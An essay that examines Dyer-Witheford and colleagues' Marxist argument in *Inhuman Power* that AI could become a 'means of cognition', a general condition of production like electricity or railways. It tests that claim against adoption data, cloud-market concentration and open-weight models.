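# Nick Dyer-Witheford on AI as a "means of cognition" and an infrastructure of capitalism

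## The book and the Marxist ideas it uses

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue that artificial intelligence could become an infrastructure of capitalism that every firm takes for granted, as it now does electricity and telecommunications. They call AI in that role the "means of cognition", a term modelled on Karl Marx's "means of communication and transport". In 2019 they thought that this change, if it came at all, was still in its earliest phases.

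Dyer-Witheford is a media scholar at the University of Western Ontario. He has written about technology and capitalism since *Cyber-Marx* (1999). His later books include one on the video game industry, one on the world's digital workforce and a 2025 book with Alessandra Mularoni on the big US technology companies. Kjøsen teaches in the same faculty and works on logistics and retailing as well as AI. Steinhoff was a doctoral candidate there when the book came out, writing a dissertation about work in the AI industry. In DigiLabour's August 2019 interview, *Dyer-Witheford: AI Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford called his account of the book a personal interpretation and said that his co-authors might stress other parts of it.

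The title comes from the young Marx, who wrote in 1844 that in the end "an inhuman power rules over everything". He was describing workers who had lost control over what they made and how they made it. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues see AI as the culmination of that process, the point at which the market system becomes independent of human control.

The book has three main chapters, each more speculative than the last. The first, "Means of Cognition", contains the infrastructure argument and a survey of the companies that make AI. The second discusses automation and class, including the "social factory", an idea from Italian Marxism that the conflict between capital and workers runs through schools, households and shops as well as workplaces. The third is about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could reason flexibly about unfamiliar problems. According to Bozkurt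 (2023), in a review also titled *Inhuman Power*, the authors suggest that such a machine might cease to be equipment and become a kind of worker.

In a short conclusion, the authors consider what a communist AI would look like. They doubt it would be enough for a socialist movement to take over the AI that capitalist firms have built and add a universal basic income. They look instead to collective ownership and to giving workers a part in building and governing the systems. Some of them are also interested in a communist transhumanism, meaning the use of technology to remake human beings under common ownership, whereas Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that he leans towards the "de-growth" movement and less reliance on AI.

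The publisher's summary of *Inhuman Power* is much less cautious than the opening chapter. It predicts that AI will make humanity obsolete, or turn it into a species of transhuman wage workers, unless a communist revolution intervenes. A reader can accept the infrastructure argument without accepting this prediction.

### What the authors argue against

Dyer-Witheford dismisses the liberal view that AI is one more stage of market progress, with side effects that retraining and privacy rules can fix. He expected this view from liberals, but he told DigiLabour that the left's complacency surprised him. The book's introduction largely argues against other left-wing writers.

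Some of them play down AI. The authors' example is Astra Taylor, whose essay "The Automation Charade" (2018) belongs to a body of work on the people who clean the data, monitor the computations and keep supposedly automatic systems running. Khreiche reports in *Book Review* (2020) that the authors accept much of Taylor's argument, including that employers use talk of automation to intimidate workers. They still think that she and others like her understate what the machines can do. Dyer-Witheford conceded in the interview that suspicion of the hype contained much truth "for the moment", but doubted that it would hold in the long run.

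AI can rely on hidden labour and still be infrastructure, just as roads need repair crews and power grids need line workers. Taylor's evidence is therefore much stronger against the claim that AI has already replaced people than against the claim that firms may come to depend on it.

Other writers on the left welcome automation as a way out of capitalism. The book's authors have in mind Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams's *Inventing the Future*, Paul Mason's *Postcapitalism* and Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*. This current, usually called left accelerationism, broadly holds that the left should push automation forward and detach it from capitalism, so that people no longer have to work for wages to live. According to Gordon (2021), in *Left Accelerationism, Transhumanism and the Dialectic*, such writers typically rely heavily on one section of Marx's *Grundrisse*, the notebooks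 he drafted in the winter of 1857–58. Dyer-Witheford objects that they adopt Marx's most optimistic ideas and drop his account of machinery as a means of domination. Automation might free people from capital, but it might also allow capital to do without people.

He included himself in the criticism. His earlier work contributed to post-operaismo, a current of Italian Marxism that places great hopes in the knowledge and cooperation of living workers and expected them to turn computers and networks to their own purposes. The rise of Google, Amazon and Facebook changed his mind.

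The authors propose what they call an "abyssal" view rather than a compromise between the two camps. They argue that nobody can know where AI is heading and that the left ought to feel "political vertigo" about it. They call the present "actually-existing AI-capitalism", after the "actually-existing socialism" of the Soviet bloc. They mean a phase of experimental and uneven adoption, which might last far longer than enthusiasts expect, stall and collapse, or grow into a different kind of capitalism or another society entirely. This forecast is hard to fault because it allows for nearly every outcome. The claim about infrastructure is a better test of the book because it is narrower and evidence can count for or against it.

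### A bakery in Marx's terms

The example of a small bakery makes Marx's vocabulary easier to follow. The bakery has an oven and one baker. The owner buys flour and gas, and a public road runs past the door.

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx divided a firm's spending according to how it affects the value of the product. Spending on means of production, such as a bakery's oven, flour and gas, is *constant capital*, so called because in his theory these things only pass on the value they already have. Flour worth £80 contributes £80 to the value of the bread. Likewise, a machine that costs £150 can never add more than £150 to the value of what it helps to make, however useful it is. Spending on wages is *variable capital*. It buys the baker's capacity to work, and her work adds new value.

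Suppose the oven cost £30,000 and lasts 3,000 working days, so £10 of its value goes into each day's bread. Flour and gas cost £100 a day. The baker earns £120 for eight hours, and each hour of her work adds £30 of new value. After four hours she has added as much as her wage, and she works four more. The day's bread is worth £350, of which £110 comes from the oven, flour and gas and £240 from her labour. The bread cost the owner £230, including her wage. The remaining £120 is *surplus value*, the value that workers add beyond their wages, which in Marx's theory is the source of profit.

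Most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject the premise that labour alone adds new value. Within the theory, it means that a machine can increase output without increasing the new value added. Marx imagined an invention that let a spinner process in 6 hours the cotton that used to take 36. She still adds only six hours' worth of value, but she produces six times as much yarn in that time, so each pound contains a sixth of the new value it had before. In the extreme case, a bakery with no workers adds no new value. This is why it matters to Marxists whether an advanced AI would count as equipment or as a worker.

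In *Capital Volume II* Marx also divided the same spending by how its value returns to the owner. The oven is *fixed capital* because it lasts through many rounds of baking and its value comes back gradually, in the price of thousands of loaves. Flour, gas and wages are *circulating capital* because their whole value comes back each time the owner sells a batch. Marx called it a fundamental mistake to confuse this pair of terms with constant and variable capital. In the bakery, the two pairs line up as follows.

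| Spending | By its effect on value | By how its value returns |
|---|---|---|
| Oven | Constant | Fixed |
| Flour and gas | Constant | Circulating |
| Baker's wage | Variable | Circulating |

Whether a thing counts as fixed capital depends on how it is used, whatever its physical nature. In Marx's example, an ox that pulls a plough is fixed capital, and an ox that a farmer raises for beef is circulating capital. An oven in the manufacturer's showroom is goods for sale, and it becomes fixed capital when a baker starts to bake with it.

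*Circulation* is a broader term than *circulating capital*. It covers buying, selling, moving and financing commodities, as distinct from making them. The distinction is not sharp, though. In the *Grundrisse*, Marx counted transporting goods to market as part of production, because he thought a product is really finished only when it is there.

### The road outside

The table omits the road, which the bakery needs to bring in flour and send out bread. Roads are part of what Marx called the *general conditions of production*. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues define these as the technologies, institutions and practices that form the environment for capitalist production in a given place and time. In Chapter 15 of the first volume of *Capital*, on machinery and modern industry, Marx had transport and communication in mind. He argued that new methods in factories and farms made a revolution in both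 necessary. In the *Grundrisse* he named roads, canals and irrigation works, and contrasted them with the "particular conditions for one capitalist or another".

An oven is a particular condition. If the owner buys a faster one, she can undersell the bakery across the street until it buys one too. The road gives her no such advantage, since her rival also uses it, but it shapes the whole trade. It brings flour every morning, so neither bakery needs a large storeroom, and it lets both sell to cafés on the far side of town. A bakery that lost access to the road would be out of business within days. The authors base their argument about AI on this difference. They write that, as infrastructure, AI would be a presupposition of production in every firm, rather than a particular tool in the hands of individual capitalists.

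So a technology can be widespread without being a general condition of production. Every bakery in a town has an oven, but the ovens are still particular conditions, because each owner bought her own and could keep baking if all the others broke down. For the same reason, counting the firms that use AI cannot show whether it has become a general condition. Better evidence would be that firms organize their work on the assumption that an AI service will be available, and have to stop when it isn't.

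Two reviewers, Khreiche and Bozkurt, write of the "general means of production", but the authors' term is "general conditions of production". Means of production include the baker's oven, so the reviewers' phrase loses the contrast on which the argument depends.

"General" does not mean public or free, either. In the *Grundrisse*, Marx discusses who builds roads and who pays for them. Communities built the early ones and governments the later ones, through forced labour or taxes. He thought private capital takes over only when someone commands a large mass of capital and accepts a slow return, which usually means a joint-stock company, and when there is enough traffic for the producers who use the road to find the toll worth paying. Where the expected profit is too small, capitalists push the cost on to the state. Marx saw private funding of such works as the mark of capitalism at its highest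 development. Speaking to DigiLabour, Dyer-Witheford makes a similar point when he recalls the fortunes of the railway tycoons.

A toll road also shows how the categories overlap. For the company that owns it, the road is fixed capital, a large outlay recovered gradually through tolls. For a baker who uses it, the road is a general condition of production, and the toll is circulating capital, like the gas bill. Marx himself classed the building of roads and other means of communication as the production of fixed capital. An AI system could likewise be fixed capital for the company that owns it and a general condition of production for everyone else.

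Marx left the concept unfinished. He ended his digression on roads by saying that he could not yet sharply define the relation of capital to the general conditions of production. The authors extend the concept to include institutions and practices. This has some basis in Marx, who describes the legal recognition of property and exchange as a general condition of production in the same notebook. But under so broad a definition, courts, schools and even a common language might qualify. Calling AI a general condition is therefore not very informative until one specifies which condition it would resemble and how firms would come to rely on it.

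### General intellect

Another phrase from the notebooks, *general intellect*, plays a large part in the book. Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *General Intellect* (2024), an entry from a dictionary of Marxism, notes that Marx used the phrase only once, in English. Matteo Pasquinelli, in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, traces it to the socialist William Thompson, who argued in 1824 that knowledge could become a power hostile to workers once machines had separated it from them.

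In the *Grundrisse*, Marx remarks that nature builds no locomotives or telegraphs. People make them, and they are "the power of knowledge, objectified". The growth of fixed capital therefore shows how far general social knowledge, which Marx calls the general intellect, has become a direct force of production. In the bakery, the baker once judged the oven's heat by hand and the dough by touch. Since then, chemists have studied yeast, engineers have designed thermostats and timers, and a modern oven controls much of the baking with a programme. The machine the owner bought now incorporates what generations of people learned about bread, so the baker she employs needs to know less of it.

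Post-operaismo writers look for the general intellect in the cooperation and knowledge of living workers, whereas Dyer-Witheford and colleagues identify it with capital's accumulated machinery, cut off from human labour. They accept that AI still depends largely on data from large numbers of connected people. In their view, AI development aims for a level of automation that would give capital an independence from labour it has never had.

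## Electricity and railways: how AI could become a shared condition of production

The infrastructure argument in the first chapter of *Inhuman Power* starts from two forecasts about AI. In 2014 the technology writer Kevin Kelly predicted a "common utility" of cheap and reliable machine intelligence, which would be "supremely boring" but would still change the world economy. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, called AI "the new electricity" and said he had a hard time thinking of an industry it would not transform within several years. *Inhuman Power* asks what would follow, in Marx's terms, if they were right.

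Marx described an earlier change of this kind. Machine spinning made machine weaving necessary, he wrote, and the two together forced changes in bleaching, printing and dyeing. The transport and communications that industry had inherited from the age of hand manufacture became "unbearable trammels" on factories that produced in haste and sold to the whole world, and railways, steamers and telegraphs gradually replaced them. The new transport changed industry in turn, because railways and steamers needed iron parts too large to forge or bore by hand, and engineers built giant machines to make them.

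Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors argue that if AI becomes the new electricity, firms will use it for more than replacing staff in particular workplaces. It will become the basis for reorganizing the whole economy, and firms will take machine perception and reasoning for granted, as they do a telephone connection. The authors insist on distinguishing the means of cognition from "cognitive capitalism", a post-operaismo name for an economy that depends on its workers' knowledge, because the cognition they have in mind belongs to capital's machines.

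The parallel with Marx is looser than it looks. Marx could point to factories that had already outgrown the roads and canals, whereas Ng and Kelly start from the technology and predict that uses will follow. Firms today may face a comparable obstacle. They collect far more calls, documents and camera footage than their employees can go through, so a shortage of skilled attention may hold them back as slow transport held back mill owners. Showing this would take evidence from each industry, which a forecast doesn't provide.

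The forecasters also had a commercial interest in AI. Ng, for example, founded Landing AI in 2017 to sell AI to manufacturers. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors cite one estimate that the AI industry had revenue of $126 billion in 2015 and another that the whole world spent only $19.1 billion on AI in 2018, and remark that the self-interest of vendors and consultants often drives such figures. Dyer-Witheford nevertheless took the sales talk seriously as a statement of intent. He told DigiLabour that the largest AI developers want to sell capacities that other businesses "cannot do without on a day to day basis". They have enough money that they will probably try, but that doesn't mean their customers will come to depend on them.

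### The stages of AI-capitalism

*Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, Non.copyriot's long review of the book, describes the phases of capitalism into which the authors fit this change. Fordism was the era of the assembly line, and post-Fordism was the era of global logistics and computer networks. Actually-existing AI-capitalism is a middle phase before a fully developed AI-capitalism, in which AI is as essential as electricity or the internet was to earlier periods. The review also uses "fully developed AI-capitalism" for a world with artificial general intelligence that can improve its own design. The infrastructure argument doesn't depend on anything so remote, since a technology can be indispensable without being able to reason about everything.

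To support their view that the change had barely begun by 2019, the authors cited a 2017 survey of people at an applied AI conference, in which adoption remained low and most of the major successes came from the largest technology companies. People who go to AI conferences are presumably keener on AI than most, so adoption among ordinary firms was probably even lower.

AI had also had one false start as an industry. In the 1980s small companies sold "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules to a specialist task. Each took a lot of labour to write and update, and worked only in its own narrow field. Developers tried and failed to make generic versions that would suit any business. A program that works for only one kind of customer can hardly become a condition of production for everyone. Machine learning removed the need to write the rules by hand, but most of the systems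 the book surveys were still built for one purpose, such as targeting advertisements or steering a car. With the language models that followed ChatGPT, the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer a customer's complaint. This makes the book's argument more plausible now than it was in 2019.

### Chatbots, smart cities and connected devices

Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors give the chatbot, a program that converses in text or speech, as an example of a modest beginning. According to Non.copyriot, they treat it as an interface between a firm and its customers that learns from its conversations and could replace web shops and technical help lines. A much larger example is the smart city, where sensors and cameras exchange data so that software can adjust traffic, energy supply and other urban flows. The Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects and machines with network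 connections, does the same in homes, factories and warehouses. In the fullest version, which engineers call ambient intelligence, the devices act together and respond to people before anyone gives a command.

Of these examples, the smart city fits the concept best. If a city's traffic lights respond to a system that predicts congestion, every delivery van benefits, including one owned by a baker who has never bought any AI. A bakery that has come to rely on quick deliveries will suffer if the system fails. A shop's own chatbot is closer to an oven, since the shop can choose a better one than its rival has. AI in retail would become more like a road if customers got used to shopping through their own AI assistants, because shops would then have to deal with those assistants or lose the sale.

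The smart city has also been the slowest to arrive. Alphabet's subsidiary Sidewalk Labs abandoned the best-known scheme, a waterfront district in Toronto, in May 2020 after long protests over its data collection. The company blamed economic uncertainty. Chatbots have done far better than one would have guessed from the clumsy versions of 2019.

### Three tests

The authors name no threshold at which AI would count as a general condition of production. Their argument does suggest three tests, although they never set them out themselves:

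1. Do most firms use AI?
2. Does production stop, or become uncompetitive, without it?
3. Do firms draw it from a common service, as they draw power from a grid?

A technology needs to pass all three tests. For bakeries, ovens pass the first two but fail the third. Payroll software often comes as a common service, but a firm that lost it could pay its staff by other means.

The third test is stricter than Dyer-Witheford's own usage. His list of past general conditions in DigiLabour starts with the roads, canals and sailing ships of merchant capitalism, followed by the railways, telegraphs and electrical power of industrial capitalism. He also included steam-powered machinery, even though a mill owned its own steam engine. A possible defence, found in Non.copyriot's summary, is that machinery itself can become a general condition once machines produce other machines and every firm can get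 enough of them. But a plentiful supply of ovens would also meet that standard, so the contrast between the oven and the road would disappear.

Electricity passes all three tests today, but it took decades to do so. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how slowly American factories adopted it. In 1899, about seventeen years after Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York, electric motors provided only about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Many owners had simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own small motor and could arrange the factory floor to suit the flow of work. By about 1920 electricity supplied more than half of factory power. Many early users generated their own, so for them it was still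 a particular condition, like the baker's oven. It became a general one as they closed their generating plants and bought from the grid. Users now depend on the grid so heavily that when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, factories, trains and card payments stopped.

Railways show that the first test has to include indirect use. A village bakery in 1880 might never have sent bread by train, but its flour or the coal for its oven probably came by rail. Railways pass the third test easily, because they generally carried any customer's goods for a fee. The second test is harder to apply, because existing firms can depend on a technology that the economy as a whole could have done without. Robert Fogel, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), calculated that the United States of 1890 would have lost less than 5% of its national product if it had relied on waterways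 and wagons. His imaginary economy had been able to dig extra canals, but a steelworks that had grown up beside the tracks had no such canal to use when the trains stopped.

### Where AI stands

In official surveys from 2025, well under half of firms reported using AI directly. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2025 about one in ten said they had used it "in producing goods or services". Later that year the bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 17%. Presumably many of the additional firms were using AI for marketing, accounts and other office work, much of which Marx would have assigned to circulation rather than production.

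Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks enterprises with at least ten employees whether they use any of several AI technologies, including text analysis, speech recognition and machine learning. In 2025, 20% said they did, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among enterprises with at least 250 employees, the share was 55%. Large European firms therefore pass the first test, while small ones are far from passing it. These figures are about a year old and adoption was rising quickly, so the present shares are probably higher.

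They also leave out indirect use, which mattered for railways. *Inhuman Power* notes that by 2019 machine learning had guided online advertisements and recommendations for over a decade. A small shop that finds its customers through Google or Facebook depends on those systems, yet its owner could truthfully answer in a survey that the business uses no AI. For such shops, AI may already have been a general condition of selling when the book came out, several years before it became a general condition of production.

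The evidence on the second test is much weaker. On 10 June 2025, six weeks after the Iberian blackout, ChatGPT was disrupted for more than ten hours. Its users could wait, switch to a competing model or do the work themselves, while factories had no such choice during the blackout. Because this outage affected only one supplier, a fairer comparison would be the loss of all the leading models at once, but even that would have stopped few production lines in 2025. Being uncompetitive without AI is a lower bar, and some trades will reach it sooner. Programming is the most likely, because AI can do much of the work itself. But a firm can also be uncompetitive without a modern oven, so this kind of dependence counts towards a general condition of production only if AI also meets the third test.

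AI does best on the third test. A law firm and a bakery can rent the same model over the internet and pay for what they use, without owning a specialized computer. Some firms run models on their own machines, as factories once ran their own generators. Who owns the service and on what terms others may use it are separate questions.

### Is cognition like current?

An obvious objection to comparing AI with electricity is that electricity is uniform, so a firm has no need to inspect it on arrival, while AI models differ in quality and any of them can give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one. In *Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, an extract from their book on the technology companies, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni (2026) allow that generative AI may "simply not work out", because chatbots invent answers and because models trained only on the output of other models may degenerate. This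 is more cautious than anything Ng or Kelly said. However, the stock-market scare that Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni cite in support dates from August 2024, and models have become far more capable since.

The best reply is that infrastructure doesn't have to be uniform. Early power companies supplied incompatible currents and voltages, and Japan still runs on two frequencies. The authors also modelled their term on the means of communication and transport, such as roads and ships, which have always varied in quality and speed. Merchants depended on ships even though some sank, and insured their cargo against the loss.

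This answers the point about uniformity, but errors raise a separate difficulty. A firm that has to check an AI's work must keep people who know enough to check it, and those people could carry on if the service failed. Unreliability therefore limits the dependence that would make AI a general condition. As models improve, firms will be tempted to let those people go, and dependence will grow just as errors become rarer and harder to spot. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni suggest that unexplained AI failures, including industrial shutdowns, could become the "social weather" of a later capitalism. Such shutdowns would require this kind of dependence, because an AI failure can close a factory only if the factory relies on AI.

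Many economists would find low adoption figures unsurprising at this stage. They class AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or the computer, because it has uses across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017) that such technologies take a long time to raise productivity, mainly because firms must first invest in new skills, processes and equipment. David's factory owners are the standard illustration. The economists' category is wider than Marx's, however. The steam engine was a general-purpose technology even when every mill had its own, so AI could fulfil the economists' expectations and still never become the means of cognition.

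People can also use the comparison with electricity in 1899 to excuse low adoption too readily, since a technology may have the same 5% share whether it is about to spread or stall. Changes inside firms are better evidence. American factories depended on the grid once they had scrapped their steam engines and rebuilt their floors around electric motors. The equivalent for AI would be firms that no longer employ anyone who could do the work without it.

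## Cloud platforms and free software: who controls the infrastructure

Firms that rent AI depend on its owners, and in 2019 Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors expected those owners to be few. *Inhuman Power* cites a survey of more than 3,000 companies involved in AI worldwide, but treats six American companies as preeminent: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. It calls them oligopolists, meaning a few sellers that together dominate a market.

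### Data, specialists and computing power

Five of the six had large stores of data about what people searched for, bought, watched and wrote to each other. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, so this data gave the five a head start. In his doctoral thesis, *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour*, Steinhoff (2019) explains why the lead tends to grow. Better predictions attract more users, who produce more data, which improves the predictions. A start-up needs data to build its product, but it can't get that data until people use the product. One start-up's chief executive told him that large companies had "a huge defensive moat".

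IBM was the exception. Its program Watson beat human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then tried to sell it to hospitals and health insurers. IBM had no search engine or social network to supply data, so it had to buy smaller medical research firms to get it. In 2018 it laid off many of the division's staff. The authors admit that IBM's rigid organization may have been partly to blame, so the case doesn't prove that data is all that matters.

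Specialists were scarce too. By one count, 22,000 people in the world had the doctoral training to work in AI research, and only about 3,000 of them were looking for a job. In 2014 Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, a London laboratory with 50 employees and no product. Steinhoff thinks such scarcity could give workers power, because people who run an infrastructure can stop it, as dockers can stop trade. OpenAI's staff tried to use this kind of power in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. The board agreed, but the staff's threat depended on another company, Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs.

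Computing power was the tech giants' remaining advantage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers over the internet, a business known as the cloud, and almost all the AI start-ups in Steinhoff's account bought computing power from them.

Computing has since become more important, and data somewhat less so. OpenAI trained its early language models largely on text from the public web, which other companies could also collect, but it could not afford the computers it needed. When it gave up its purely non-profit form in 2019, it cited the need to spend billions on cloud computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed a cloud company, but not its own search engine or social network, to beat Google to the first hugely popular chatbot.

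### Free tools and paid services

Most of the software for building AI is free. It is open source, which means that anyone may use it, inspect it and change it. A post-operaismo writer might see this as the cooperation of living workers escaping from capital. The authors of *Inhuman Power* argue that the large companies channel the cooperation towards their own platforms. Steinhoff's account of TensorFlow, a set of machine-learning tools that Google released in 2015, makes the steps clear:

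1. Google gives the tools away, so start-ups and students adopt them.
2. Outside programmers correct and extend the tools without being on Google's payroll.
3. People who have learned TensorFlow build their products with it, and Google can hire them without having to train them.
4. Google designs chips that run TensorFlow especially fast and rents them out through its cloud.

Google thus gives the software away and earns its money from the computing. In 2017, only TensorFlow users could get the speed advantage of Google's chips.

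The last step is the weakest, because Facebook's competing set of tools, PyTorch, overtook TensorFlow among researchers even though Facebook had no cloud to sell. PyTorch runs on everybody's cloud, and Google had to adapt its own chips to it. More durable control came from software that was never open. A chief executive told Steinhoff that nearly everything his company used was open source, but that every machine-learning researcher also used a proprietary package from Nvidia, a chip designer that was not one of the book's six companies.

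The book's example of the open-source strategy is GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. According to Project Syndicate's *Don't Buy Bezosware*, Microsoft's chief executive Steve Ballmer called open-source software "a cancer" in 2001, yet the company joined the Linux Foundation, which supports such software, in 2016. Two years later it agreed to buy GitHub for $7.5 billion. Khreiche reads the purchase as Microsoft's recognition that its long-term growth would require control over the means of cognition. The book lists the benefits that big companies see in open source as free programming, a source of recruits and "a strategic site for attracting users to their platforms".

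What Microsoft did after this argument was published fits it well. In 2021 GitHub introduced Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. It used an OpenAI model trained on public code, including code on GitHub, and from 2022 most individual users had to pay $10 a month for it. Programmers who had shared their code for free might now have to pay for a service built partly from it. But rivals could also train on public code, and newer assistants such as Cursor have won many of the same customers, so buying GitHub gave Microsoft an early lead in AI programming rather than control of it.

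### Who pays for the road?

Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors identify "lavish" state support as another reason why AI might become a general condition of production. Governments wanted AI for economic growth, administration and war. Steinhoff reports that the US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015, that Canada launched a $125 million strategy in 2017, and that France promised €1.5 billion in 2018. Some of this money reached companies indirectly, because they hired professors and graduate students from universities. Tax exemptions for data centres support companies more directly. The campaign group Good Jobs First found in 2025 that these exemptions were costing at least ten US states more than $100 million a year each.

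The mixture of private ownership and public money would not have surprised Marx. He argued that private capital builds roads when it has enough money and the roads have enough paying traffic. His example in the *Grundrisse* is the first railway between Liverpool and Manchester, which cotton brokers and manufacturers already needed. He contrasts it with the United States, where railways might also be needed but their direct benefit to production could be too small to attract investors.

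American private capital put roughly $286 billion into AI in 2025, nearly as much as the Chinese government has pledged for five years, according to *Who serves whom?*, a review from the Institute of Current World Affairs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, reports that companies owned 40% of the computing power in its sample in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The sample covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity. By Marx's measure of private funding, capitalism has gone further with AI than it had with most railways.

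Much of the new computing capacity is being built for demand that may not come, whereas the Liverpool line served demand that already existed. Marx also allowed for building ahead of demand, since a road can create the traffic that makes it profitable, and competition between nations can make a railway necessary before a country's own industry needs it. He expected many of the first investors to go bankrupt, after which the works would become profitable for second or third owners who had bought them cheaply. Something similar happened to the fibre-optic cables that telephone companies laid in the 1990s. ICWA notes that US AI companies are still losing money and borrowing more and more to build. A crash could therefore ruin some of today's owners but leave the infrastructure in use, probably owned by whichever companies still had cash.

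Marx is less useful on the terms of use, which matter most to a firm that depends on infrastructure someone else owns. American railways charged favoured customers less, and some owned coal mines whose competitors had to ship by the same line. Congress banned unjust discrimination in rates in 1887, and in 1906 it barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Cloud companies are in a comparable position. Microsoft, for example, rents computers to software firms that compete with its own programs. Steinhoff mentions a very similar remedy, US senator Elizabeth Warren's 2019 proposal to separate the big platforms from their owners' other businesses and run them as utilities.

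### The cloud companies and the laboratories

Steinhoff put Amazon's share of the cloud market at 35% in 2017. By the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, it had fallen to 29%, with Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. The three companies compete, but together they took more than 60% of the world's cloud spending. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched supplier each year, partly because of technical obstacles and the fees for moving data out.

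The same companies finance the laboratories that make the leading models. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission described Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received rights to a share of revenue and some rights of consultation and control. The laboratories agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' own clouds, so that money would return to the investors as sales.

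The laboratories have gained some freedom by dealing with several suppliers. In October 2025 Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI, gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In exchange, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A week later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Oracle and the newer company CoreWeave also compete for this business. OpenAI can use this competition to bargain, but it still has only a few suppliers to choose from.

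Two episodes suggest that losing a cloud provider is worse for a company than losing access to an AI model. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding-assistant start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf complained about the short notice, but it offered its customers other models and kept operating. When Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Parler was offline for about a month. Most firms would find a new host more easily than Parler, which was an unusually unpopular customer. But they would still have to move their whole business to the new cloud, which is harder than switching models, since that can be as simple as sending requests to a different address.

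### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the strongest evidence against a lasting oligopoly. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Firms are using such models for serious work. In a study reported by The Record in November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the American companies that had adopted Chinese ones. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

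A supplier with only a three-month lead would struggle to maintain a monopoly. If it raised its prices steeply, it would lose every customer who could manage with a model three months behind, which for most office work is presumably nearly all of them. If the means of cognition were simply the models, the 2019 argument about oligopoly would be very hard to defend.

Running a large model still takes more computers than most firms own. A company that downloads Kimi will often run it on machines rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Free models may even help the cloud companies, as free tools were supposed to, by making the software cheap while customers still pay for the computing. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison came from Amazon and was about six months behind the closed leaders. Open weights do weaken the cloud companies in one respect, because a customer can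 move the same model to another cloud or to its own machines. The argument about control therefore holds up much better for computing than for models.

### From cognition to circulation

Dyer-Witheford's next book, written with Mularoni, moves the argument from production to circulation. Its title, *Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, is their name for the US technology sector led by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. The 2019 list of six companies included IBM but not Nvidia or Tesla. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni (2025) explain in *A Spectre Haunts the Planet* that the name builds on Nick Srnicek's "platform capitalism" and Tiziana Terranova's "Corporate Platform Complex". They use it to stress that these companies automate sales, advertising, logistics and finance.

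The bakery shows why that could be so profitable. The owner spends £220 a day on flour, gas and wages. If the cafés she supplies pay after 30 days, she has £6,600 tied up at any time. If an online payment service gets her the money after ten days, she needs only £2,200 and can use the other £4,400 to hire a second baker. In Marx's theory, the payment service adds no value to the bread, but it lets her use the same capital to employ more labour, which does add value.

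Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni (2025), in *Diagrams of Cybernetic Circulation*, argue that AI came out of this business. Google and Uber were using it to run search and ride-hailing before ChatGPT appeared, and the new models use the big companies' data. Firms such as OpenAI sell AI as a commodity to customers who use it in production. This history is only partly right. Advertising did pay for much of the research at Google, including the 2017 paper behind most of today's language models, but that paper came from work on translation, and the chips that made such models practical were first developed for video games.

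The phrase "means of cognition" does not appear in the closing pages of *Diagrams of Cybernetic Circulation* or the published part of its preface, but the idea does. The book compares the big technology companies to the railways of Marx's time, which made circulation a branch of production. Marx's list of the general conditions of production included works that ease circulation as well as works that raise output. The emphasis has changed since the 2019 book, which asked what would happen if every producer came to rely on AI. *Diagrams of Cybernetic Circulation* is about companies that every seller already relies on.

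In those closing pages Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni also argue that the largest companies now eagerly advocate "human alignment" rules, meaning guardrails against dangerous AI behaviour. They think the companies want protection from liability and perhaps also expect strict licensing to keep out smaller rivals. Altman did propose licences for the most powerful models when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. A year later, though, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models. The law California eventually passed, in force since January 2026, requires no licence and places the heaviest burden on incumbents, since its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A licence could also protect big companies from competition and the public from accidents at the same time, so the companies'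 motives don't determine whether such a rule is good.

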